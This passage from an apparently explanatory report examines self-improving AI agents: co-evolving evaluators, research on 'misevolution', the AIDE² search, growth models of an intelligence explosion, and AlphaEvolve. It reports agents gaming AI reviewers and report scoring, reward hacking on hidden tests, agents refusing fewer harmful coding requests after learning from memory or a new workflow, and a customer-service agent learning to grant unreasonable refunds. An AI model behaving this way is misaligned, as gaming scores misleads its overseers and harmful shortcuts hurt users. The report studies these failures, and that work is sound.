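### An evaluator that changes with the agents

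The Red Queen Gödel Machine is mainly an attempt to solve this problem when the evaluator is itself an AI agent. It is named after a hypothesis in biology that species must keep evolving just to hold their own against other evolving species. In *The Red Queen hypothesis*, the University of Cambridge's announcement of the work, Iacob calls a fixed test a "ceiling" on self-improvement, because once an agent passes it, the score can no longer distinguish better from worse.

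In a control run, one agent wrote scientific papers and another, which never changed, decided whether to accept them. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the papers used to check the writer, which was the highest possible score. The reviewer could no longer help the search choose between writers, and the papers could still have had flaws.

In the full system, each program in the archive contains agents that do the work, agents that evaluate it and a meta agent that edits them all. Only the outer scoring and control code stays fixed. The search runs in periods, and the evaluator may change only between them:

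```
repeat until the budget runs out:
    search for better agents while the evaluator stays frozen
    at the next checkpoint:
        test the evaluator and its challengers on trusted examples
        if a challenger does better:
            install it as the new evaluator
            erase every score that depended on the old one
```

The trusted examples are cases with known answers, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected and proofs that people graded. To replace the current evaluator, a challenger has to beat it on these examples under a pessimistic estimate, like the one used to pick the Huxley-Gödel Machine's final agent. If the two tie, the current evaluator stays.

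This rule limits how much worse a replacement can be. Let Q be an evaluator's true accuracy on the trusted examples, and suppose that every estimate of Q is off by at most η. In the worst case, the search overestimates the new evaluator by η and underestimates the old one by η, so

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

If each estimated score is within 3 points of the evaluator's true score on the full set of trusted examples, a replacement evaluator can score at most 6 points lower than the one it replaces. If the search scores every candidate exactly on the full set, each replacement is an improvement on that set. These guarantees cover only the trusted examples, not the new papers, proofs or programs that the evaluator will judge next.

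Iacob and colleagues found that a new evaluator lastingly changed the ranking of agents only when they erased the old scores. When they kept those scores, the new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.90 or higher. Even with erasure, the strongest lineages tended to survive.

Replacing the evaluator means scoring old agents again. To limit this, the system doubles the interval between checkpoints each time. Even if it re-scored everything so far at every checkpoint, a run of 12,288 evaluations would need fewer than 25,000 extra scorings, whereas replacing the evaluator after every evaluation could require about 75 million. In practice, the system re-scores an old agent only when the search returns to it.

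Iacob and colleagues compared their system with one that combines the agents of *Hyperagents* with the search method of the Huxley-Gödel Machine and keeps the evaluator fixed. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, a reviewer agent judged the coder's work alongside the benchmark's own tests. Using GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, the best coder solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks, against 75.0% for the fixed-evaluator system. That is a lead of two of the 28 tasks, and it shrank to one at high effort. On Polyglot, their system scored 71.7% against 69.9%, a lead of three tasks out of 166, and its search used roughly 26% to 42% fewer tokens.

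It is doubtful that the reviewer caused the gain on DeepSWE. The search replaced the reviewer 11 times, including three times before it produced the best coder. In those three cases, the new reviewer did better on the trusted examples. Yet every reviewer before the last one accepted more than 80% of the patches that had failed the tests, and Iacob and colleagues say that such a reviewer gives the search almost no signal. The gain may instead have come from chance or from edits to code that the coder and the reviewer share, which made up most of the accepted changes.

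The last reviewer was better at telling working patches from failing ones. On 337 patches that it and an earlier reviewer both judged, it accepted 19% of the failing ones, compared with 85% for its predecessors. But it also accepted only 47% of the working ones, down from 89%. Its accuracy, averaged over working and failing patches, was 64%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Doing better on trusted examples evidently does not guarantee that an evaluator will be useful in the search itself.

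### Where the trusted examples run out

For coding, the benchmark's tests can show when a reviewer is wrong. For scientific papers, the trusted examples can check the reviewer's verdicts on old papers, but no one knows the correct verdict on a paper an agent has just written. Iacob and colleagues therefore had a panel of four AI reviewers judge 100 papers from each writer.

| AI reviewer | Accepts from the fixed-evaluator writer | Accepts from the best co-evolved writer |
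|---|---|---|
| Existing reviewer from Sakana AI | 1% | 5% |
| Reviewer from *Hyperagents* | 12% | 40% |
| Reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search | 64% | 86% |
| Reviewer from the Red Queen search | 10% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 40.5% |

All four AI reviewers preferred the co-evolved writer, which is better evidence than one reviewer's approval. With the same amount of search as the older system, a co-evolved writer already reached 38.8%. But the reviewers disagreed about how good the papers were, accepting between 5% and 86% of the same set. The table shows that the writer became better at satisfying AI reviewers. No human reviewer saw the papers, so it remains open whether they became better science.

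The researchers found that the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search was biased toward AI-written papers, accepting them up to 1.91 times as often as human ones. After replacing a reviewer in their own system, they collected the AI-written papers it had accepted and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of both AI-written and human papers. It was 80% accurate on held-out human papers, compared with 88% for the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search. Equal acceptance rates are only right if the AI-written papers are as good as the human ones, and the method treats the earlier acceptances as mistakes without checking them.

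The experiment on mathematical proofs is a clearer warning. Three AI graders marked solutions to 20 Olympiad problems, and one of them had evolved with the new prover. The table shows the share of proofs that each grader gave full marks.

| Grader | Prover designed by people | Prover from the fixed-evaluator search | Best co-evolved prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing AI grader | 55% | 45% | 40% |
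| Grader from the fixed-evaluator search | 55% | 45% | 45% |
| Grader that co-evolved with the new prover | 55% | 45% | 60% |

The graders agreed on the share of proofs that earned full marks for the first two provers. For the co-evolved prover, the co-evolved grader gave full marks to 12 proofs, while the others gave them to 8 and 9. The sample is small, and the co-evolved grader was the most accurate on held-out proofs with human marks, so it may have recognised sound proofs that the others missed. But the same pattern would also appear if the prover had learned to write proofs that this grader overrates. On a scale from 0 to 7, the co-evolved prover averaged 4.33 and the prover designed by people averaged 4.07. Without the co-evolved grader, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08, so the co-evolved prover no longer led.

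In a blog post about the system, Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that trusted examples stop the evaluator from drifting but also limit it to what those examples can measure. They propose adding further objectives and keeping the examples only as a guardrail. The adversarial reviewer was a first attempt, and it shows that this is difficult because each added objective brings in an assumption that the trusted examples cannot test.

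Scoring with a few trusted examples can work much better than scoring with none. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds its scoring method from many small fault detectors while the agents improve their skills. Ten trusted examples guide the scoring method, and the researchers audit it with a separate set that it never reads. On code, database queries and written reports, the system achieved between 88% and 110% of the improvement it made when given correct answers or the best available scoring guide. When the researchers removed the safeguards based on trusted examples, the scoring method collapsed into a detector that no longer measured anything useful.

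Even with the safeguards, agents learned to game the scoring of reports. An independent judge revealed the problem, and adding one detector fixed it. Another judge then preferred the new reports to the original ones in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference. So a small trusted set can help a lot, but this loop also needed an outside judge.

### Behaviour that the score ignores

Even a perfect measure of coding ability would not show whether an agent still refuses to write harmful software. SWE-bench consists of legitimate bug fixes and feature requests, so an agent that has stopped refusing harmful requests can score as well as before. Zhang and colleagues warn that a self-improving loop could amplify such problems over successive generations if its benchmark leaves out safety. An edit that removes a safety check and gains a few points will spread to later versions like any other improvement.

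In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of decline in agents that learn from their own activity. They coined "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to unintended harm, and studied how it can arise through changes to the agent's model weights, memory, tools or workflow.

The researchers found that models that trained on tasks they had generated themselves became less safe, even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. An agent that had trained itself to use a computer no longer refused some harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

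A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified three times and wrote down the strategies it had learned. With these notes in its prompt, it refused far fewer requests for harmful code, even though the model had not changed. A workflow search on ordinary programming problems, using a different model, had a similar effect.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After an added safety instruction |
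|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Carried out harmful requests | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Carried out harmful requests | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow, which looked harmless, made three separate attempts at each task and chose the best. If the model refuses 36.3% of the time on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it refuses on all three 4.8% of the time (0.363³), close to the measured 5.6%. Attempts by the same model are not fully independent, so the match may be partly a coincidence. Still, it shows how a sensible way to get more correct answers can also produce more harmful ones. Shao and colleagues also found that the selection step tended to choose the most detailed solution, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous.

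An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from its memory about what users want. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had concluded that refunds earn good ratings, and its safety record had fallen sharply. In 40 hand-written cases of this kind, seven leading models chose a harmful shortcut 71.8% of the time on average when they had such memories, and never without them. The cases were designed to be tempting, so the figure does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

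In one of the tool experiments, agents made a tool for a harmless job and then reused it where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of these second jobs were unsafe, because the tool had a vulnerability or the agent applied it carelessly. In another experiment, agents had to decide whether to turn public code with hidden malicious parts into a tool. The most cautious model refused only 7.3% of the time. These results show that agents can build dangerous tools into themselves, but unlike the memory and workflow experiments, they don't show safety declining over time.

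Most of the remedies were sentences added to a prompt. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, reduced harmful shortcuts from 71.8% to 51.4%. The largest improvement came from asking the agent to check outside code for safety before using it, which raised one model's refusals from 7.3% to 69.0% but still let through almost a third of the malicious code. For the model that had trained itself, the remedy was additional safety training, which raised its rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

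A scaffold-only archive such as the Darwin Gödel Machine lacks the first of the four routes because its model's weights never change, but it has the other three. Its agents write their own tools and alter their workflow, and the agents in *Hyperagents* also built a memory. The best Darwin Gödel Machine agent developed a workflow much like the one in Shao and colleagues' experiment. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in their agents, but coding benchmarks without harmful requests could not have shown a fall in refusals.

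They suggest that a self-improving system could also improve its own safety if the score included it. The experiment with the invented test logs was a first trial of that idea, since honesty about tool use is a safety property. It produced both agent 96 and agent 114. A safety test that excluded failing agents from the archive, but awarded no points, would make the search less likely to favour tricks. It would still admit any agent whose edits happened to fool the test, so its evidence would have to come from outside the code that agents can change.

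## Whether the improvements compound

Improvements compound when earlier ones make later ones larger, quicker or cheaper. Otherwise they only add up, as when an agent gains a line editor and later a way to shorten long conversations. An agent's score can therefore reflect real gains and rise for many rounds without any compounding. Robeyns and colleagues hoped that improvements would compound in SICA, and Good's intelligence explosion depends on it.

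### Growth that slows, holds steady or speeds up

Suppose a system improves itself in rounds, and each gain is a fixed fraction q of the one before. If the first gain is g and q is not exactly 1, the total after n rounds is

g + gq + gq² + … + gqⁿ⁻¹ = g(1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q).

When q is below 1, the term qⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches g/(1 − q) and never passes it. When q is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. With a first gain of 10 units, the difference looks like this:

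| q | Total after 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 19.6 | 24.8 | 25.0 |
| 1.0 | 30.0 | 100 | 500 |
| 1.1 | 33.1 | 159 | 11,639 |

The system improves every round in all three rows, so a rising curve isn't enough to distinguish them. After three rounds, the second and third rows differ by only 3 units, which measurement noise could easily hide. Gains can also shrink without the total reaching a ceiling. If the nth round adds 10/n units, the total gain is about 29 units after ten rounds and 75 after a thousand, and it grows without limit.

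In the simplest continuous version, the speed at which capability A grows depends on A itself:

dA/dt = c × Aʳ.

Here c is a constant, and r measures how strongly present capability feeds back into growth. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the previous one. With A starting at 1 and c set to 0.1 per month, the doublings take this many months:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third |
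|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 16.6 |
| 1.0 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 1.5 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 2.9 |

With r below 1, growth never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With r equal to 1, growth is exponential. With r above 1, the doubling times shrink so fast that their sum is finite. In the last row, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 20 months. No real system can do that, so the formula must fail before then.

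An intelligence explosion in the strong sense requires r to stay above 1 for a long time. The rounds with q = 1.1 don't meet this standard because, although their gains keep getting larger, capability in the long run rises by about 10% a round, which is ordinary exponential growth.

### Why a percentage score can't settle it

A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so its gains must eventually shrink however fast the agent improves. Suppose an agent's odds of solving a task start at 1 to 8 and double every round. Its success rate goes from 11% to 20%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 80%, 89% and 94%. The gains are 9, 13, 17, 17, 13, 9 and 5 points. Progress measured by the success rate speeds up and then slows down, although the odds double every round.

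*Hyperagents* uses this effect to defend small gains at high scores, noting that going from 0.7 to 0.8 is usually harder than from 0.0 to 0.1. That is reasonable, but the same effect makes the early part of a curve hard to interpret. In those experiments, much of the first rise came from fixing the answer format.

Converting scores to odds removes some of the distortion. In the ELITE search that Ren and colleagues examined most closely, the first successor raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, which multiplied the odds by 3.0. The next four successors together added 5 points, which multiplied the odds by only about 1.5, so the 100% ceiling doesn't fully explain the slowdown. Odds are still an imperfect scale, because they depend on how many easy and hard tasks the benchmark contains.

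Compute is a better unit. If an old version needs $100 of computing to reach some result and a new one needs $50, the new version is twice as efficient. A later version might need $25, and the scale sets no limit on further improvement.

Gains also have to be measured against the compute used to achieve them. If one round gains 10 points with one unit of compute and a later round gains 12 with two, the return per unit of compute has fallen from 10 points to 6. *Hyperagents* measures progress by round, so a steeper curve could simply mean that the agent used more compute in each round. The paper includes cost estimates but leaves a comparison at equal compute to later work.

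### When AI systems do the research

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, applied this kind of model to AI software as a whole. They considered a future in which AI systems can do all the work of AI research. Better software would then amount to a larger and better research staff, even with the same stock of computer chips. They call a runaway process of this kind a software intelligence explosion.

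Whether the improvements compound depends mainly on the returns to research, meaning the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Eth and Davidson call this number r. This report calls it d, for doublings, because it is related to the exponent in the growth formula but not identical to it.

Doubling the total effort a second time takes twice as much work as the first time. If d is 2, software quality doubles twice during the first doubling of effort, which makes the AI researchers four times as productive. They then do twice the work at four times the speed, so the second doubling takes half as long as the first. If d is 1, they work twice as fast, and the second doubling takes as long as the first. If d is one half, they work only 41% faster, and the second doubling takes longer. Because r = 2 − 1/d, r and d both pass the threshold for acceleration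 at 1.

Eth and Davidson argued that the returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate, which makes such an explosion plausible. A follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, also models the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research and the distance to the effective limits of software. Progress cannot pass those limits, however high the returns. Both papers draw heavily on estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), so the follow-up does not independently confirm the value of d on which the first paper depends.

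Because d compares progress with the effort spent, it already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which is a common objection. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reported that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That is a little over four doublings of effort, while chip density doubled about twenty times over the same four decades, so d for chips is roughly 5. Research can thus become much harder while its returns stay well above the threshold. The objection is stronger as a claim about the future, because returns may fall as the remaining ideas run out, and past data cannot show when that will happen.

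The other main objection is that researchers need compute to run experiments, and a cleverer researcher would still have to wait for the results. If a quarter of research time goes on experiments that cannot run any faster, even instant thinking would speed up research at most fourfold. In a milder version of the objection, doubling the quality of the AI researchers speeds up research by only 41%, and progress accelerates only if d exceeds 2, rather than 1. The objection weakens if better software also reduces the compute that experiments need, for instance by getting the same information from a smaller test.

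Both objections apply to agents that edit their scaffolds, probably with more force. Most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's budget went on testing, and an agent that edits more skilfully still has to be tested. Good ideas for a scaffold may also run out sooner than good ideas for AI software in general. For example, an agent that can only overwrite whole files gains a lot from a better editing tool, but it can make that discovery only once.

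### Continuing from an earlier run

*Hyperagents* tested whether improvements from one run help in the next. The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot reward design, and let them continue evolving for 200 rounds on grading Olympiad mathematics. This time the agents could keep editing their improvement procedure. The best agents reached a median score of 0.640 (0.550–0.720). Runs that began with the initial agent reached 0.610 (0.510–0.680), and the difference was not significant. The researchers nevertheless see the higher median as a sign that improvements may accumulate across runs.

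In the earlier transfer test, the evolved meta agents stayed fixed and raised the score from zero to 0.630 in 50 rounds. When they could also keep improving, they reached only 0.640 after 200 rounds, and the runs that began with the one-line meta agent almost caught up. An evolved meta agent evidently provides a head start, but if its advantage compounded, its lead should have widened over the longer run.

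A ceiling on scores could produce the same result. ProofAutoGrader, an existing human-designed grader, scores 0.670 on the same test, so all the runs may have been approaching the best score that the task and the model allow. In that case, runs that improve at different rates would still end with similar scores.

The researchers also tried a stronger starting point, giving an evolved meta agent ProofAutoGrader itself as the task agent to improve. After 200 rounds, the best version scored 0.700 on the 100 test problems, three problems ahead of the original. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601, while the average grading error hardly changed, from 0.178 to 0.175. Most of the gain came from giving more intermediate marks where the old grader had tended to choose an extreme. The evolved meta agent could therefore still improve a good human design, though the gain was far smaller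 than the one from a broken starting agent.

Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds in all these settings. The researchers suspect that the fixed tasks and evaluation signal caused this, and propose letting both change along with the agents. They say their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". New tasks should set off another rise if the fixed tasks caused the plateau, but will help much less if the agents have run out of good scaffold changes for that model.

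### AIDE²: eight days of rewriting a research agent

The company Weco AI addressed the compute problem more directly. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system with two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a task with a measurable result, such as training a predictive model or writing a fast scheduling program. It tries one solution after another until it has spent a fixed sum on using the language model and running its code. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code.

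The research agent sees a public score for each solution it tries. The outer loop judges the agent by a private score on data that the agent never sees:

grade of agent a = average private score of the solutions that a submits.

Every version gets the same budget for each task, so a higher grade has to come from spending it better. The frozen models were Claude Opus 4.7 in the outer loop and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash in the inner one.

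Like SICA, AIDE² always edits the version with the best grade so far, which makes the search vulnerable to noise in the grades. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single lucky grade can make a worse agent the starting point for all later versions.

The main run tried 99 rewrites over eight days and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. AIDE_human, the production version that Weco's staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

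The number of acceptances is weak evidence of a sustained trend, although Srikanth and colleagues treat it as a sign of one. If 100 agents differed only by luck, the nth one would have a 1-in-n chance of being the best so far, and a new best would appear about four times after the first agent. The three runs averaged 4.3 acceptances. The comparison is rough, because each rewrite builds on the current best and some rewrites do not run at all, but it means that the case for real improvement has to rest on results on new tasks.

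There the evidence is good. The table shows scores on four benchmarks that played no part in the search, with standard errors.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Agent from step 85 | AIDE_human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest optimisation problems) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
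| FML-Bench (research codebases) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather model) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent clearly beat the human-tuned agent, AIDE_human, on ALE-Bench. On the weather task, both evolved agents found the same kind of solution in all three runs, while the starting agent and AIDE_human each found a comparable one at most once. On the other two benchmarks, the final agent and AIDE_human scored too close together to tell which was better. The claim that eight days of search beat two years of human work also needs qualifying, because on ALE-Bench, where the lead was most convincing, AIDE_human did no better than the stripped-down starting agent.

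The gains were smaller later in the run. On ALE-Bench, the score rose by 177 in the first 47 steps and by 77 in the next 38. On the other three benchmarks, the agent from step 47 already matched the final one, within the margin of error. Two intervals are too few to estimate q, but they look more like slowing than acceleration.

The changes themselves also suggest that the supply of possible improvements shrinks over time. The starting agent put the full history of its attempts into each prompt, so the prompts kept growing. The final agent uses a short summary, which makes a typical prompt about 7 times shorter on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. Shorter prompts allow more attempts under a fixed budget, but this saving can be made only once.

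Its new search method may have more lasting value. The starting agent always built on its best solution. The final agent divides its attempts among five strategies, such as an aggressive rewrite or a simple robust approach, using the same upper-confidence-bound idea that agents in *Hyperagents* adopted for picking parents. Every five steps, it also continues the best solution so far under a different strategy. This resembles a small archive inside the agent, although the outer loop keeps no such variety.

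### Less gaming, and a repaired scorer

The search also made the agents less likely to game a test that it had not used. Srikanth and colleagues asked agents to speed up small programs for graphics chips, measured each program on its own, and then inserted it into the training of three neural networks to see how much of the speed-up remained. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% at step 85. AIDE_human's rate was 39%. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a software company's blog post about Weco's July announcement, gives earlier figures of 63% for the starting agent, 34% for the final one and 42% for AIDE_human.

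The later figures cover 38 cases, so the rates correspond to about 21, 15 and 12 cases. The fall from 21 to 12 is probably real, but the final agent's lead over AIDE_human is only three cases. The measure also includes overfitting that involves no cheating.

The reason the rate fell is less clear. The final agent's prompts include a reminder that a hidden test will decide the score and that general solutions are better. Its code also rejects nearly empty answers and includes a rule meant to avoid solutions that scored high by luck. Noqta credits all three as a defence against reward hacking. But when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the last rule on the held-out runs, they found it had never changed which solution the agent chose. They do not claim to know which rewrites produced the decline.

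Another edit fixed a fault in the evaluation. On one of the selection tasks, a single failed test case made the private scoring script crash on all the other cases, and the final agent contains a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues find it notable that the system repaired the fault when it could have exploited it. The repair seems harmless, but it shows that code inside the agent could affect the agent's own grade. Some of the rise from 0.703 to 0.778 may come from the patch. This problem does not affect the results on the four outside benchmarks.

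### The improved agent as improver

None of these gains could compound in the main run, because AIDE_human made every rewrite. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next round edits, but it does not meet Wu and colleagues' stricter definition. In the main run, AIDE² is closer to ADAS, in which a fixed agent improves another.

The researchers tried using the improved agent as the improver, in what they call an ignition test. They put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop for 50 steps and compared it with AIDE_human in the same role. Both worked on the same starting code, and each had three runs.

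The average final grade was 0.780 with the evolved agent in charge and 0.782 with AIDE_human. The evolved agent's average reached its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for AIDE_human. That would be a large difference in speed, but results varied too much for three runs of each agent to establish it. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and claim only that the evolved agent was not obviously worse at the job. According to Noqta, Weco said in July that it did not believe its current system was near an intelligence explosion.

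The similar final grades may be weak evidence that the improvers are equally good. The main run also ended near 0.78 (0.778), which may be about the best grade that scaffold changes can achieve with Gemini 3 Flash on these tasks. If so, a good improver and a mediocre one would both end there, and we could distinguish them only by their speed. The difference between 20 and 40 steps would then be worth testing in a larger trial.

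The choice of opponent also limits what the test can show about compounding. AIDE_human discovered the evolved agent, so it was the right opponent for deciding whether to hand over the outer loop, but it did not descend from the starting agent. Testing whether a lineage gets better at improving agents would require putting the starting agent, the agent from step 47 and the agent from step 85 in charge of the outer loop in turn. Comparing the three would give two successive changes in that ability, the minimum needed to begin estimating whether the changes are growing.

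### An experiment that would decide it

Such an experiment would take improvers from several points along one lineage, for example after 0, 25, 50 and 100 rounds. Researchers should fix these points in advance, because picking the agents with the best scores would favour lucky ones. Wang and colleagues also found that the agents with the best scores are not necessarily the best improvers.

Each improver would use the same frozen model and the same total amount of compute, including compute spent on failed edits and tests. Otherwise a newer model or a larger budget could account for the improvement, as can happen when laboratories measure how much AI speeds up their own research. The tasks would have to be new to every version in the lineage.

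Two measurements are necessary, because an improver's skill and the difficulty of its next job can rise together. In the first, every improver starts with the same simple agent, as in the imp@k test in *Hyperagents*. In the second, every improver works on the latest version of its own lineage. Suppose the gains, in some unit without a ceiling, came out like this:

| Improver | Gain on the same simple agent | Gain on its own latest version |
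|---|---|---|
| Initial | 10 | 10 |
| After 50 rounds | 15 | 8 |
| After 100 rounds | 20 | 6 |

The first column would show real recursive improvement, since the last improver is twice as good as the first. The second column would show that progress was still slowing, because the remaining improvements had become harder more quickly than the improver had become better. Progress accelerates only if the values in the second column rise. The transfer test provided two values for the first column, one for an initial improver and one for an evolved improver, but it measured rounds rather than compute. Neither the transfer test nor the ignition test produced a series of values for the second column.

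The comparison should also include a fixed improver carefully written by people, which would be a stronger baseline than a one-line prompt. Rong He's simulation showed that selection alone can raise a score, so another useful control would be to spend the whole budget on extra attempts by the initial improver.

The hardest requirement to meet is the number of repeats. In the continuation test, the five runs of each kind spread over about 0.17, which suggests a standard deviation near 0.07. At that spread, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.03 between the two kinds would require about 90 runs of each, while a difference of 0.15 would usually show up with about five. The published result therefore makes a large lasting advantage unlikely, but a small one remains quite possible. Srikanth and colleagues consider a conclusive version of their test prohibitively expensive, because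 every repeat is a complete search and testing the candidates costs more than proposing them. Cheaper tasks would help if they left room for improvement. A twofold difference between successive improvers could then show up in a handful of runs, though telling a q of 0.95 from a q of 1.05 would take far more.

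## From rewriting an agent's tools to training better models

However fast a scaffold search improves, the frozen model limits how far it can go. A scaffold controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and how many attempts it gets. Suppose the model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the scaffold can tell when an attempt has worked. With n independent attempts, the chance of success is

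1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task in one attempt, 20 independent attempts raise the chance to 64%. If it has a 0.01% chance, 20 attempts raise it to only 0.2%, and reaching 50% would take about 7,000. Better tools can raise the chance per attempt, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's text-replacement command did, but only as far as the model can use them. Training can raise it on many tasks at once. Newer models in a simple scaffold have since far outscored the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent on SWE-bench Verified.

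This limit is only practical, because a scaffold is a program, and a program can collect data and train a new model. An agent could get past the limit by rewriting its model's training code, but *Darwin Gödel Machine* leaves that step to future work.

Cost is one obstacle. Testing an edited scaffold on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, but testing a change to training means training a model. If each training run cost $100,000, a search with 80 children would cost $8 million. Using smaller models would cost less, but a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. An evolutionary archive is therefore easiest to use on parts of training that a computer can test quickly.

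### AlphaEvolve and Gemini

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms, is the clearest case of such an archive improving the model that the search runs on. Its archive is a database of candidate programs for a given problem, not of agents (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, and marks the code blocks the system may change.

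In each round, AlphaEvolve takes a parent program from the database, and other programs as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. A Gemini model proposes changes to the parent. AlphaEvolve applies them, runs the evaluator and stores the new program with its results. The faster Gemini 2.0 Flash produces many ideas, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributes a better one.

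The database combines ideas from two older methods. MAP-Elites sorts programs into cells by their features and keeps the best one in each cell, so a short program, for example, might compete only with other short ones. Island models divide the programs into groups that evolve mostly separately, so one early success does not take over the whole population. When Novikov and colleagues removed the evolutionary part and gave the model the same starting program every time, results got worse on both problems they tried. On one of these problems, using only a smaller language model also gave worse results than the full system. A better Gemini should therefore improve AlphaEvolve, which is half of a self-improving loop.

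The other half is AlphaEvolve's effect on Gemini. Training Gemini involves multiplying very large grids of numbers. The chips work through them in smaller tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the grids and the chip's design. Google's engineers had already written a rule for choosing the size. AlphaEvolve searched for a better one, scoring each candidate by its running time on real chips. A bad rule could slow the calculation but not make it wrong. Novikov and colleagues collected grid shapes from actual use, gave half of them to the search and kept the rest for testing.

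The new rule made this piece of code 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The code must therefore have taken up about 5% of the training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved. The search took days, while engineers had needed months for such work. In another project, AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres.

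Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say they take months to improve the next AlphaEvolve. Halving the training time through savings of 1% would take 69 of them, or about 17 years at one per quarter. A company can look for many savings at once, and some may be larger. But a shorter training run doesn't in itself make a model more capable. Google could use the saved time for more training, but 1% more would barely change the result. A more direct route would be to train the next model to produce by itself the kind of solutions that AlphaEvolve finds through a long search. Novikov and colleagues suggest this as a next step but don't claim to have done it.

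In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update on the system's first year, described the system as a regular tool for designing Google's next AI chips. The system had also taken two days to find better rules for managing fast temporary storage, a job that had taken people months. The update gives no new figure for the reduction in Gemini's training time, and a Google Cloud post updated in July still gives the original 1%. The largest training gains in the update come from customers. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, trained its models of the forces between atoms roughly four times faster, and the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. Their code may have had more room for improvement than Google's.

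### Can agents design better training?

Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, distinguish three ways to improve training: running the same calculations faster, choosing better data, and changing the learning algorithm. AlphaEvolve's tile rule speeds up calculations, and such gains end once the chips are working at full capacity. A better learning algorithm gets more capability out of every later training run. Chi and colleagues therefore argue that if self-improvement is to compound, most of the compounding has to come from algorithms.

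Their benchmark tests whether agents can find such algorithms. Each of its ten research projects has a different kind of training or model-editing algorithm. An agent has four hours and one Nvidia B300 chip to rewrite a project's code, and it can check its ideas with a quick approximate test. The researchers then keep only the code, run it from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the resulting model with an evaluator that the agent could not access. They run and score the original code the same way.

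A score of 0.1 means that the new code does as well as the original, and 1.0 is a perfect result. For an improvement, the score is

0.1 + 0.9 × (new − original) / (perfect − original).

In one project, the agent has to combine 72 image-recognition models into one. The original code has an accuracy of 0.686. The best agent raised this to 0.701, which gave it a score of 0.143.

Chi and colleagues tested six models at various levels of reasoning effort, making 290 attempts. The average score was 0.166, and Claude Opus 5 did best with 0.250. These scores look worse than they are because a perfect score is often out of reach. In one project, a perfect score would require a model with only 1.5 billion parameters to solve every problem on a hard programming test. No human researchers took the test, so we can't tell from the scores how far agents are behind people. But 124 of the attempts scored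 below 0.1, meaning the agent made the code worse or delivered no usable model.

Two projects account for much of the average, which falls to about 0.125 without them. In one of the two, a small model learns to solve a puzzle by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The agents with perfect scores instead generated puzzles, computed the best moves and trained the model to copy them. This was clever, but it works only where a program can already compute the right answer, and AI companies mostly want to train models for tasks where no program can.

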